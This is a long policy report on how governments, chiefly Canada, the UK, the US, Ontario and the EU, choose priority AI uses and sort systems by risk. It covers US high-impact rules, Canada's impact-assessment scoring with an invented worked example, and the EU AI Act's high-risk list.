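# Making AI safe for government use: how priorities, risk rules and applied research shape public-sector deployment

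## Applied AI in government and the research meant to make it safe

Applied AI in government is AI that a public body uses to do its own work or to serve the public. A tax office may use it to pick returns for inspection, a veterans' hospital to summarise medical records, and a city to answer questions about permits. The term excludes AI that a government only regulates, such as a chatbot a private company sells to consumers. Ministers prioritise some uses for money, speed or political attention because they expect a large benefit. Departments then have to make those systems safe enough for people who often have no other provider.

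In November 2024 Canada set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a research body with C$50 million to spend over five years. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), Mitch Davies, president of the federal National Research Council of Canada, promised that the council would lead projects to reduce risks in AI systems "crucial to government priorities and Canada's innovation objectives".

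Davies did not say who decides which systems are crucial. The announcement gave cybersecurity as an example, and Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, added national security. Brooks also mentioned health care, but under a separate programme at the research organisation CIFAR, where researchers propose the questions. Neither account mentions welfare payments or tax, where a wrong decision directly affects a household. Researchers can measure how often a fraud score is wrong, but some remedies are outside their control, since only the department can stop using the score.

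### Three kinds of system

The risks of government AI depend on the kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into five classes, separating them wherever a technical difference changes what an official, a citizen or an auditor can do. Three broader kinds are enough for most questions about safety in a public service.

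A scoring system ranks or flags people or cases from data about them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one in child protection. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores a family's risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The tool is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability. Its developers fitted the weights to historical child-welfare records. An auditor can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. Other scoring systems use methods, such as deep neural networks, whose learned logic even experts cannot usefully inspect, so an auditor has to feed in cases and study the resulting scores.

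A general-purpose model, usually a language model, can do many tasks and is not built for any one public service. Public bodies use such models as assistants for staff or as chatbots for the public. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for instance, used models from outside suppliers to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Much of the appeal is that a city can adopt a tool like this without AI engineers of its own, but it gives up control over how the model was trained and on what data. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that public bodies also tend to leave evaluation to the maker, relying on its general test scores and never properly testing the model on the task they will use it for.

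An agent takes several steps and uses tools or other software to complete a task. The public-service example, Estonia's Bürokratt, is still partly a plan. It began as a chatbot with hand-written rules, and its developers are adding a language model that can query state databases on a citizen's behalf. In the long run they want it to coordinate the agents of separate government bodies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can alter an outside system before anyone has reviewed the result. Someone therefore has to watch the process as it runs and be able to stop it.

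Language models are not yet typical of the AI that governments use. *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review of 200 use cases by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found long-standing rules-based systems, selective use of machine learning and only limited generative AI. Evidence about one kind of system often does not apply to another. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in public administration and found that 41% drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support.

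### Why a public service is different

People who claim unemployment benefit usually have only one office to claim it from, so they can't switch providers the way a bank customer who dislikes a chatbot can. The office can also do things that no bank can do on its own authority, and other parts of the state have greater powers, including taking a child into care.

A bad rule in software can also do more harm than a careless caseworker, because it affects everyone the software covers rather than one caseload. Rystrøm and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a benefits program that rejects any applicant with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral and any official could read it, but it may exclude women who have been on maternity leave, and it would do so in every office.

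An official decision, unlike a shop's recommendation, also needs a legal basis and a fair procedure, and the person affected must be able to contest it. Canada's federal rules for automated decisions reflect this. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must assess a system's impacts, be transparent about it, ensure its quality, offer recourse and report publicly. A system that is right in nearly every case can still fall short of these duties if the person it gets wrong cannot find out why or have the case reopened.

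### Who does what

A central policy office writes the rules for every department. In Canada this is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat; in the United States it is the Office of Management and Budget, which also collects each agency's list of AI uses.

The department that deploys a system runs the service and is responsible for it. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this responsibility falls on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system, unless the head of the department names someone else.

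Vendors supply much of the technology. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed US federal uses for which agencies reported who developed the system. Agencies did not report this for most of the uses they listed, so the true share could differ considerably. When a department buys a system, the vendor initially holds much of the evidence about its safety.

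A safety institute studies the risks of AI and ways to test for them. Canada's institute is meant to assess risks, test systems and develop guidance, but its founding announcement gave it no power to approve or halt a department's system. An auditor works from outside the department. In the United Kingdom, *The NAO's AI Strategy* commits the National Audit Office to providing independent assurance over how the bodies it audits use AI.

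The claimants, patients and travellers affected by a government AI system did not choose it and may not know that it exists. They are often the first to notice a mistake, but this is of little use if they have nowhere to report it. Only 8 of 36 countries had a citizen feedback or complaint mechanism for government AI, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026).

### A safe model can make an unsafe service

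Much of the best-known work on AI safety concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Researchers ask whether such a model would help someone build a bioweapon or could evade human control. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this upstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety is the older practice of safety engineering. Engineers start from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and work out which human or technical failures could cause it.

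Their example is a humanoid robot, which poses different dangers in a care home and a factory even though the machine is identical. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move without warning, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control is a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they begin work.

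The MyCity chatbot had the same problem. It told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. A test for weapons knowledge would not have caught that answer. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the failure to deployment without enough testing in the chatbot's own domain, local law and regulation. Catching it requires a system evaluation, which tests the whole service as deployed, including its model, data, software, staff and procedures.

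Staff belong on that list because many safeguards consist of a person checking the output. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If a department approved a system on the understanding that an official would review each case, and that official has since left, the service is less safe even though the model hasn't changed.

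A system can also cause harm while working exactly as its designers intended. Engineers call this problem "safety of the intended function" and treat it separately from failure. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers traditionally assumed the intended function was safe. The six-month benefits rule would be an example of this kind of harm, since its code has no bug.

Researchers disagree about how far to push this argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI safety is not a property of models. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safeguards belong in the surrounding system or the setting, but argues that some belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Government practice supports the reply. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that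 102 US federal uses run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A fault in a shared model could affect many of those uses at once, which safety engineers call a common mode failure, so it makes sense to fix such a fault once, in the model. But each agency has to check for itself whether Copilot correctly answers questions about that agency's rules.

Published AI safety research focuses more on models themselves than on how they are used. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six US universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes areas of use, a broad category that includes medical and financial settings, misinformation and hallucinations (false statements that a model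 presents as fact). The method was fairly crude because it relied on keyword searches of titles and abstracts, and public services were not a category. The study also covered only generative AI, so it left out the substantial literature on scoring systems in welfare and policing. The finding is still concerning for chatbots and agents, because the companies hold the usage logs and incident reports that would show how their models behave in use, and outside researchers mostly cannot see them.

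### How widely governments use AI

The OECD found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of the 36 member countries it surveyed. Governments use it for internal processes in 31 countries and in public services in 27, but only 14 require a risk assessment before deployment and 11 carry out audits afterwards. The survey describes 2023 and 2024, and neither the United States nor Germany took part, so today's figures are probably higher.

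The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, meaning roughly that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those. Brookings puts the rise in total uses since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 figure. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to list research and development projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory omits the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and it includes pilots and retired systems, so 3,611 is not the number of AI systems now in use in the US government.

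Canada published its first federal register of AI uses in November 2025, with entries ranging from early research to fully deployed tools (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, across 42 institutions, and found that 86% were for internal use.

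The label "internal" is perhaps more reassuring than it should be. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* describes a Transport Canada program that screens inbound air cargo before take-off and flags shipments that might conceal explosives. A shipper may never deal with the software but can still have cargo held because of it. Das and colleagues also found that the register describes the technology in some detail but leaves unclear the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty involved in operating it. A test of the model alone would not cover these parts of the service.

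An AI system reaches the public through a series of decisions, and a fault can get through at any of them. Ministers name a use as a priority, and officials then judge how much harm it could do. Before buying, officials need to know how scoring systems, chatbots and agents have failed elsewhere, because they can ask vendors for evidence only about failures they have thought of. Testing follows the purchase, and human review, appeals and monitoring follow once the service is running. Government research programmes run alongside these steps, and their value to the public depends a good deal on whether they study the systems that ministers want to use quickly.

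## How governments choose which AI uses are priorities

Governments choose their priority uses of AI in several ways. A cabinet can publish a national strategy that lists favoured sectors, or fund one large goal, such as shorter hospital waits. A prime minister can sponsor flagship projects. A central digital team can build one tool and offer it to every department, and departments can nominate their own uses.

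Some of these choices are much vaguer than others. "Health" on a list of sectors could mean software that searches for new drugs or software that decides which patient sees a specialist first. Officials can't assess the risk of a choice that vague, which partly explains why they tend to consider risk late. A flagship project usually names a particular tool, so officials could ask about harm when they choose it.

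### Canada's priority sectors and health mission

Canada released its national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026), the strategy includes more than C$2 billion in spending, though the government had already announced some of the measures.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* names five priority sectors: health and life sciences, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. The government chose them mostly for economic reasons, as it wants to concentrate investment where Canada "can build and hold a global leadership position". Agriculture is included because Canada is a leading food exporter, and manufacturing because firms are short of workers. Investments in these sectors will also favour dual-use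 applications, which have both civilian and military uses. Public services are not one of the five sectors, although they overlap with health.

Health also gets the first of the government's "AI missions", which are meant to bring researchers, companies and governments together around one public problem. The mission starts with C$200 million. Ministers chose health because the universal public system produces a lot of data, the country has strong clinical research, and everyone depends on the service. They hope AI will widen access to family doctors, shorten emergency-room waits and reduce doctors' paperwork. Another C$200 million goes to health data, half to link existing datasets and half to extend VITAL, a platform for hospital data, to five more provinces. The government promises measurable targets for its missions but has not yet published any for health or said who will choose the projects.

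The strategy's best evidence for the health mission is CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It monitors patients' blood pressure, heart rate and other data, and warns staff hours before someone is likely to deteriorate. A study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* found that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital began using it. Few government AI projects have shown such an important result. But the result comes from one hospital, and ministers want to use the model across the country. They give no figure for false alarms, which could become a serious problem in a ward with fewer nurses.

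In the strategy's short section on public services, the government says it wants AI to process applications faster and help it understand what the public needs. It commits to a new Office of Digital Transformation, which will speed up the buying and delivery of AI across federal departments, and a fellowship programme to bring in people who can buy, evaluate and deploy it. Neither commitment comes with a budget, and ministers do not say which services should go first. They promise high standards of transparency, privacy and accountability, with a human in the loop for "meaningful decisions and tasks", but do not define that phrase.

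Under the strategy, the government also wants to be an "anchor customer" whose contracts help Canadian AI companies grow. This gives departments a reason to buy a system regardless of whether it will improve service for claimants.

Security is the priority use most closely linked to safety work. The Canadian government plans to work with police and intelligence agencies to speed up applied AI research, testing and deployment for fraud prevention, cyber defence and threat detection. It lists this work alongside C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

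### How Canadian departments pick their own uses

In March 2025, the Canadian government published an AI strategy for federal departments that runs to 2027. Its four priority areas are central AI capacity; policy, legislation and governance; talent and training; and engagement, transparency and value to Canadians. A working group of departments developed them, and the government discussed them with the public, industry, unions and Indigenous organisations. All four concern departments' ability to use AI well rather than what they should use it for.

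In Canada, departments largely choose their own AI priorities under what the government calls a "think AI" approach. Each department must identify three areas, programmes or services with problems that AI has a high potential to solve. It must also consider AI before defaulting to conventional software or more staff. The government says it does not want AI "at all costs" or where its use would be irresponsible, but it does not require departments to identify any area where AI should not be used.

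Departments can get some advice on risk while they choose AI uses. The strategy proposed an AI Centre of Expertise to help them find valuable uses. The centre might weigh privacy, equity, effects on staff and risk as well as cost and benefit. By mid-2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was doing some of this work, but the government still described a formal centre as something for future years. Employment and Social Development Canada went further by making intake, review and registration compulsory for its AI projects. The government is now sharing that process with other departments, and says such procedures improve oversight but add work for teams.

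The centre also picks flagship projects, which it calls lighthouse projects. A candidate must meet a need across government and be easy to scale up. The first was GCtranslate, a translation tool for public servants trained on the federal Translation Bureau's archive. It launched in one department in June 2025 and expanded to seven institutions that September. A further rollout began in April 2026 and is due to reach 43 institutions and about 270,000 users.

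GCtranslate was a fairly safe choice because the original plan was to use automatic translation for low-risk, low-value documents. Officials also wanted the project to help them work out rules and paperwork for later systems. But they can learn little from a translation tool for staff about appeals, or about what happens when software wrongly flags a claimant. Those questions may come up soon, because one idea under early study is to use AI in awarding grants, partly to detect fraud.

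### The United Kingdom's flagship projects

The British approach began with a plan that the government commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford shortly after the 2024 election. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government responded to Clifford's 50 recommendations and accepted those on public services. The method, called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", is to look for possible uses, try them on a small scale and spread the ones that work. To find these uses, the department agreed to appoint an AI lead for each of the government's missions, its main policy goals at the time.

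Clifford also recommended giving pilots quick access to small sums and adding bureaucratic controls only as the investment grows. The department agreed to look at ways of doing this. The proposal is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but a project's cost is a poor guide to the harm it could do. For example, a simple program that picks which benefit claimants to investigate could be very cheap and still harm them.

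The flagship projects, called AI Exemplars, came next. The Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025) says officials identified numerous possible uses across government and then selected the most promising. These were the projects that offered the best opportunities to use AI quickly to make services more efficient and easier to use, according to the government's guidance page, *AI Exemplars programme*.

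By January 2026 that page listed 11 projects. Several draft notes of medical consultations, hospital discharge summaries, records of probation meetings and minutes for local councils. Another turns old planning documents into data. The list also includes tools that help clinicians find lung cancer on scans, and a tax tool that targets investigations into fraud and error. The same published selection test applied to all of these projects and did not mention harm, even though a missed tumour or a wrongful tax investigation is far worse than badly written minutes. According to the page, however, clinicians review the consultation notes and keep final control of the discharge summaries.

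Projects on the list could get help from a new Public Sector AI Adoption Unit in the Government Digital Service. The unit offered technical specialists and quick prototypes, and worked with other central government teams on procurement, security assessments and frameworks for responsible AI. Some projects stayed with their department, while others became shared products or came from private suppliers. Officials said they would quickly halt projects that performed badly.

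Progress since then has been uneven. Ministers counted 38 of the 50 actions as met in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an update published that January. About 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities were using the minute-taking tool, and a third of NHS chest X-rays were AI-assisted. The Government Digital Service was more cautious in June. Its *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that departments could run pilots well but that expanding them was slow and took a lot of resources. Teams struggled to show value early, get through procurement and prepare their data, and several departments were duplicating work. The government therefore decided to back fewer, larger projects, including a national AI tutoring programme and wider use of diagnostic tools in the NHS.

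The June review's main evidence of success in probation is that AI tools had summarised more than 150,000 meetings. This shows heavy use, but the review does not show how often a summary misreported what someone on probation had said. Such errors could matter a great deal if an officer later relied on them. Officials were paying some attention to this risk, since the review describes evaluation and AI safety as areas where central support was useful.

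Political sponsorship is vulnerable because the sponsor can leave. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the science and technology department with the business department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that this raised questions about where the Government Digital Service would go. A team that had promised to help departments test and expand their tools did not know which ministry it would belong to.

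Health has remained a priority under the new government. That same month the NHS announced a major rollout of AI tools to cut waiting times (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). In August the Treasury opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy from British AI start-ups. They cover NHS productivity, more efficient computing, defence, and security testing for AI agents (HM Treasury, 2026, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). Security testing is an unusual priority because it is itself a way of making AI safer.

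Much of the new money in the October Budget went to security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million more for the AI Security Institute and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. Ministers evidently fund safety as a priority in its own right, at least where the danger is an attack or a powerful new model, which is different from an error in a department's own software.

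### Ontario's missing list

In November 2024 Ontario published a strategy called "Industrialize Artificial Intelligence Across Ontario". The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) found that the responsible ministry had no planned way to identify and prioritise uses of AI across the public service. The ministry had not studied projects elsewhere to learn which parts of government might benefit, kept no pipeline of short-, medium- and long-term projects, and had set aside no money specifically for the strategy.

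An Ontario ministry that wanted an AI system had to assess its risks and complete a workbook showing how it would comply with the province's AI rules. A steering committee then reviewed the proposal, and a council of senior technology officials approved it. Ontario could therefore judge whether a proposal was acceptable, but it had no plan for deciding which proposals it wanted. It also had not yet decided who would track a project after the committee endorsed it.

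The auditor compared Ontario with the United States and Quebec, whose strategies identified possible uses in health, energy, education, transportation, defence and the environment. In the United States, these strategies only partly determine how AI is used, because agencies start many projects themselves. In the federal inventory, services for veterans make up a large part of high-impact AI, regardless of what a strategy prioritizes.

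Ontario had also not named any AI uses that its public service must avoid, although a 2024 provincial law allows regulations to prohibit them. The auditor contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which bans social scoring by governments and, with narrow exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public spaces. The ministry accepted the recommendation to strengthen its strategy and explained that the first version had concentrated on technical support. It promised clear priorities and regular reviews, but did not specifically promise a list of prohibited uses.

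In its 2025 AI strategy, Canada's federal government undertook to identify the AI capabilities it would not pursue. During its consultations in 2024, participants had said that AI should not be used for decisions on criminal cases, hiring or eligibility for social services, because of bias and the need for individual discretion. The government's account of the strategy's first year describes a public register and stronger rules for automated decisions, but does not include a list of capabilities it has ruled out.

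### Do priority lists leave risk until later?

Canada selected its sectors for their economic promise and its lighthouse project for common need and ease of scaling, while the United Kingdom selected its exemplars for speed and efficiency. Canada's targets are also mainly economic. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and hopes that adoption will help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. It also aims to protect Canadians from AI risks but has set no numerical target for doing so.

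There is a reasonable case for choosing priority sectors before assessing risk. The risk of a system depends on its design, its data and the staff around it, and none of these exists when a minister names a sector. Software that digitises planning files and software that decides planning applications both belong to "planning", but they need very different safeguards. Officials may need a concrete proposal before they can usefully assess harm. Ontario and Employment and Social Development Canada both carry out their checks at that stage.

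Governments often commit publicly to a proposal before its trials are finished. In the January 2026 update, British ministers planned regional trials by May of an AI tool for planning decisions, with a national expansion in 2027. They hoped the tool would at first halve the time taken to decide the simplest applications and eventually allow near-instant decisions. They also said AI tutoring tools could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged children, although the trials in schools had not yet begun. An official who finds a serious fault in a system like this has to argue against a date or number that a minister has already announced.

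Officials could do a rough check earlier, at least for named tools. Before they put a tax-fraud tool on a list of flagships, they already know that it will influence whom the state investigates. They can tell before the software is finished that it deserves more scrutiny than a tool that takes meeting minutes.

Priority lists can also miss the systems that matter most to people now. Canada's immigration department uses AI models to sort applications for temporary and permanent residence and automatically identify some as eligible. The models have sped up more than 7 million routine cases, and the department also uses AI to look for patterns of fraud. Immigration is not one of the five priority sectors, so a safety programme that followed the list would have little reason to examine these systems.

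### Whether to use AI at all

In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's public benefit at face value and plan how to introduce a system without first deciding whether it is appropriate. This matters because AI already affects decisions about food assistance, Medicaid and disability payments for tens of millions of low-income people.

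Ozer and Hirsch write about US states, but some of the national plans fit their description. The British AI leads' job was to find where AI could be a solution. Under Canada's "think AI" rule, departments likewise start with AI and look for problems it could solve, although the rule's warning against adoption at all costs leaves them free to say no. If a benefits office has a backlog because its form is confusing, a better form may help more than a model that sorts the badly completed ones, but an official told to find uses for AI may never consider changing the form.

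Governments argue that people will not use AI they consider dangerous, so a government that wants adoption has to make AI safe. Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, wrote in the January 2026 update that the country would succeed only if people were confident that the technology was safe. The Government of Canada makes the same case. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in an international survey, and slightly more Canadians think AI is harmful to society than think it is good.

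This argument is convincing for a business choosing software or a shopper deciding whether to talk to a chatbot. It is much weaker for public services, where people cannot go elsewhere and their distrust does little to slow adoption. The claimants with the least choice put the least pressure on the government to make the system safe. Trust can also increase without the system becoming safer. Canada plans to expand AI training partly because it regards low literacy and low trust as barriers to adoption. Such training might make people more confident in a system without making it more accurate.

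Declining to use AI can also cause harm. If CHARTWatch prevents as many deaths elsewhere as it appears to have done in Toronto, hospitals that delay using it will lose patients they could have saved. Deciding whether to use AI therefore requires comparing it with the current service and with the best alternative without AI. Safety is a condition of adoption only if governments can stop projects that fail this comparison. The British team promised in 2025 to halt projects that performed badly, but its review ten months later does not name any that it stopped.

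## How governments sort AI systems by the harm they could do

Once a department has chosen a use for AI, officials have to assess how much harm it could do to determine which safeguards the system needs. US agencies consider how much a decision relies on the AI's output and how serious the decision is. Canadian departments answer a questionnaire that produces a score. European Union law lists high-risk uses, with exemptions for minor tasks.

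In each case, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system is the first to judge how risky it is. This is practical, since nobody else knows the system as well. It also gives people who are short of time a reason to choose a lower-risk label, and a deadline in April 2026 put US agencies under that pressure.

### The US test

The current American rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the Office of Management and Budget sent to federal agencies in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect". The effect must be on civil rights, liberties or privacy; access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services;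 health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, including classified information.

An official has to look at the decision as well as the software. If a model recommends refusing a disability claim and the caseworker mostly follows the recommendation, that use meets the test. A search tool that helps the same caseworker find the right page of the benefits manual probably does not, although the decision is just as serious.

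Many systems fall between these two, and Vought does not explain how much weight an AI's output must carry in a decision to be a "principal" basis for it. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But Vought allows in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without itself being high-impact, if the decision doesn't really rest on its output.

To leave less room for argument, Vought lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for their decisions or actions. The list covers medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of immigrants, decisions on benefits, detection of benefit fraud, federal hiring, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who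 can reverse the judgement at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the reasons.

Vought does not count a program as AI if people wrote all of its rules, so the memorandum would not cover something like the six-month unemployment rule, however many people the rule excluded.

The memorandum also leaves out AI in national security systems, where agencies follow separate policies. Intelligence agencies need not apply the high-impact safeguards to any of their AI, though Vought encourages them to. The Department of Defense must apply the safeguards to AI outside its national security systems but does not have to list individual uses, so outsiders can't check how it labels them. The public can see least about how governments use AI for security, which is one of the uses governments most want to speed up.

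### What the high-impact label requires

An agency must apply seven minimum practices to each high-impact use:

- **Testing before deployment.** The tests should reflect what the agency expects in the real world. If a vendor keeps its model and code private, the agency can query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor data to run.
- **An impact assessment.** Staff describe the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when they will reassess. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
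- **Monitoring.** Staff watch for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its setting.
- **Training.** Operators learn to interpret this particular system's output and act on it.
- **Human oversight.** Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- **Review and appeal.** People affected by a decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
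- **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment on the system, again where appropriate.

The list is fairly demanding for an agency that bought its software off the shelf. Its weak points are that the reviewer works for the same agency and that the word "appropriate" lets the agency decide when people can appeal.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. After that, an agency had to stop using AI for any high-impact use that did not comply. Under the rules as written, it could not continue while it finished the documentation.

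One of the two lawful exceptions to the practices lets an agency run a pilot without applying all of them if the pilot is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, and people can opt in or out where possible. Staff must still apply the practices where practicable.

A chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system. Only the officer can make that decision, and must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

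Much of this dates from the Biden administration. M-25-21 replaced a March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, which had separate labels for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Vought merged the two labels but kept impact assessments, testing, monitoring, training, human oversight and appeals. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, said in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the new version retained a significant number of the earlier practices. Agencies therefore had about two years, rather than one, to prepare for the April 2026 deadline.

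### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's directive on automated decisions applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, which the government describes as one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Coverage depends on the decision, so a department cannot avoid the directive by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

The department then works out the system's level with the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to at most 77.

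The calculation has two steps:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score. If it is 80% or more, the current score is the raw score minus 15%, or 0.85 × raw score.
- The current score, divided by 169, gives a percentage. Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

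Staff complete the questionnaire when they begin designing the system and again before it goes live, and the department publishes the second result. Staff must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower the level, even after the required safeguards are in place.

The weights are slightly odd, because questions about data can add up to 55 points, while questions about the system's impact on rights, health, income and the environment can add only 52. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would score 31%, which is Level II. In practice, a system that can do someone serious harm usually also uses personal data, which adds points. But the level combines several things, so the department shouldn't read it as a measure of harm alone.

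A more worrying instruction is that staff who don't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it rewards ignorance. A department that has never studied how its system treats disabled applicants could score lower than one that has studied this and found a problem. Staff can correct the score in the second assessment if they have learned more by then.

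### Scoring an invented benefits system

A hypothetical federal department wants to use AI in a disability benefit. The table lists the Secretariat's maximum points for each area of the questionnaire, but the points for each version of the system are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Checks forms for missing documents | Decides who is eligible | Decides using medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
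| Project | 22 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| System | 17 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Raw score | 169 | 40 | 66 | 92 |
| Percentage | | 24% | 39% | 54% |
| Level | | I | II | III |

The first version only checks whether an application is complete. It scores 40 points, which puts it in Level I. The department then decides that the system should rule on eligibility, using income data from the tax agency. This changes the answers about the decision, its impact and the data, which raises the score to 66 and moves the system to Level II.

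Later the team adds medical records and switches to a model whose reasoning nobody can explain. The team also realises that a wrongly refused claimant would wait months for a correction. These answers add 26 points and take the system to Level III.

The department's duties grow with the level. At Level I, it needs no peer review and does not have to notify applicants. At Level II, it must notify applicants and have the system peer reviewed. Government of Canada guidance calls for at least one expert at Levels II and III. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows the expert to be an official from a federal, provincial or municipal body, an academic, a civil society researcher or a vendor.

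The biggest change for claimants comes at Level III. Since its first version in 2019, the directive has required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the system can decide alone at Levels I and II. The duties at every level include legal advice, testing, monitoring and a way to challenge the decision.

Suppose the department promises enough safeguards to score 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%. The deduction cuts its 92 points to 78.2, or 46%, and the system drops back to Level II. It could then refuse disabled people without an official deciding each case. With 61 mitigation points, the system would get no deduction, and a person would have to make every final decision. The same could happen to any system with a raw score between 86 and 99.

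Giving departments credit for good safeguards is reasonable, but a single point, perhaps for a better audit trail, can remove a different protection that matters more to the claimant. A team that needs one more point also has a strong reason to interpret its mitigation answers in its own favor.

Real benefits systems can score low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps sort Employment Insurance work give a raw score of 30 and Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice. The department used an older version of the questionnaire. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, an update in June 2025 added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

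### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. Its classification rules, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, set out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. One covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law already requires an outside check. This includes some medical devices.

The other route matters more for public services. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas:

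- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Working in one of these areas makes a system high-risk only if its purpose matches a listed use. The listed uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and cutting or reclaiming those benefits.

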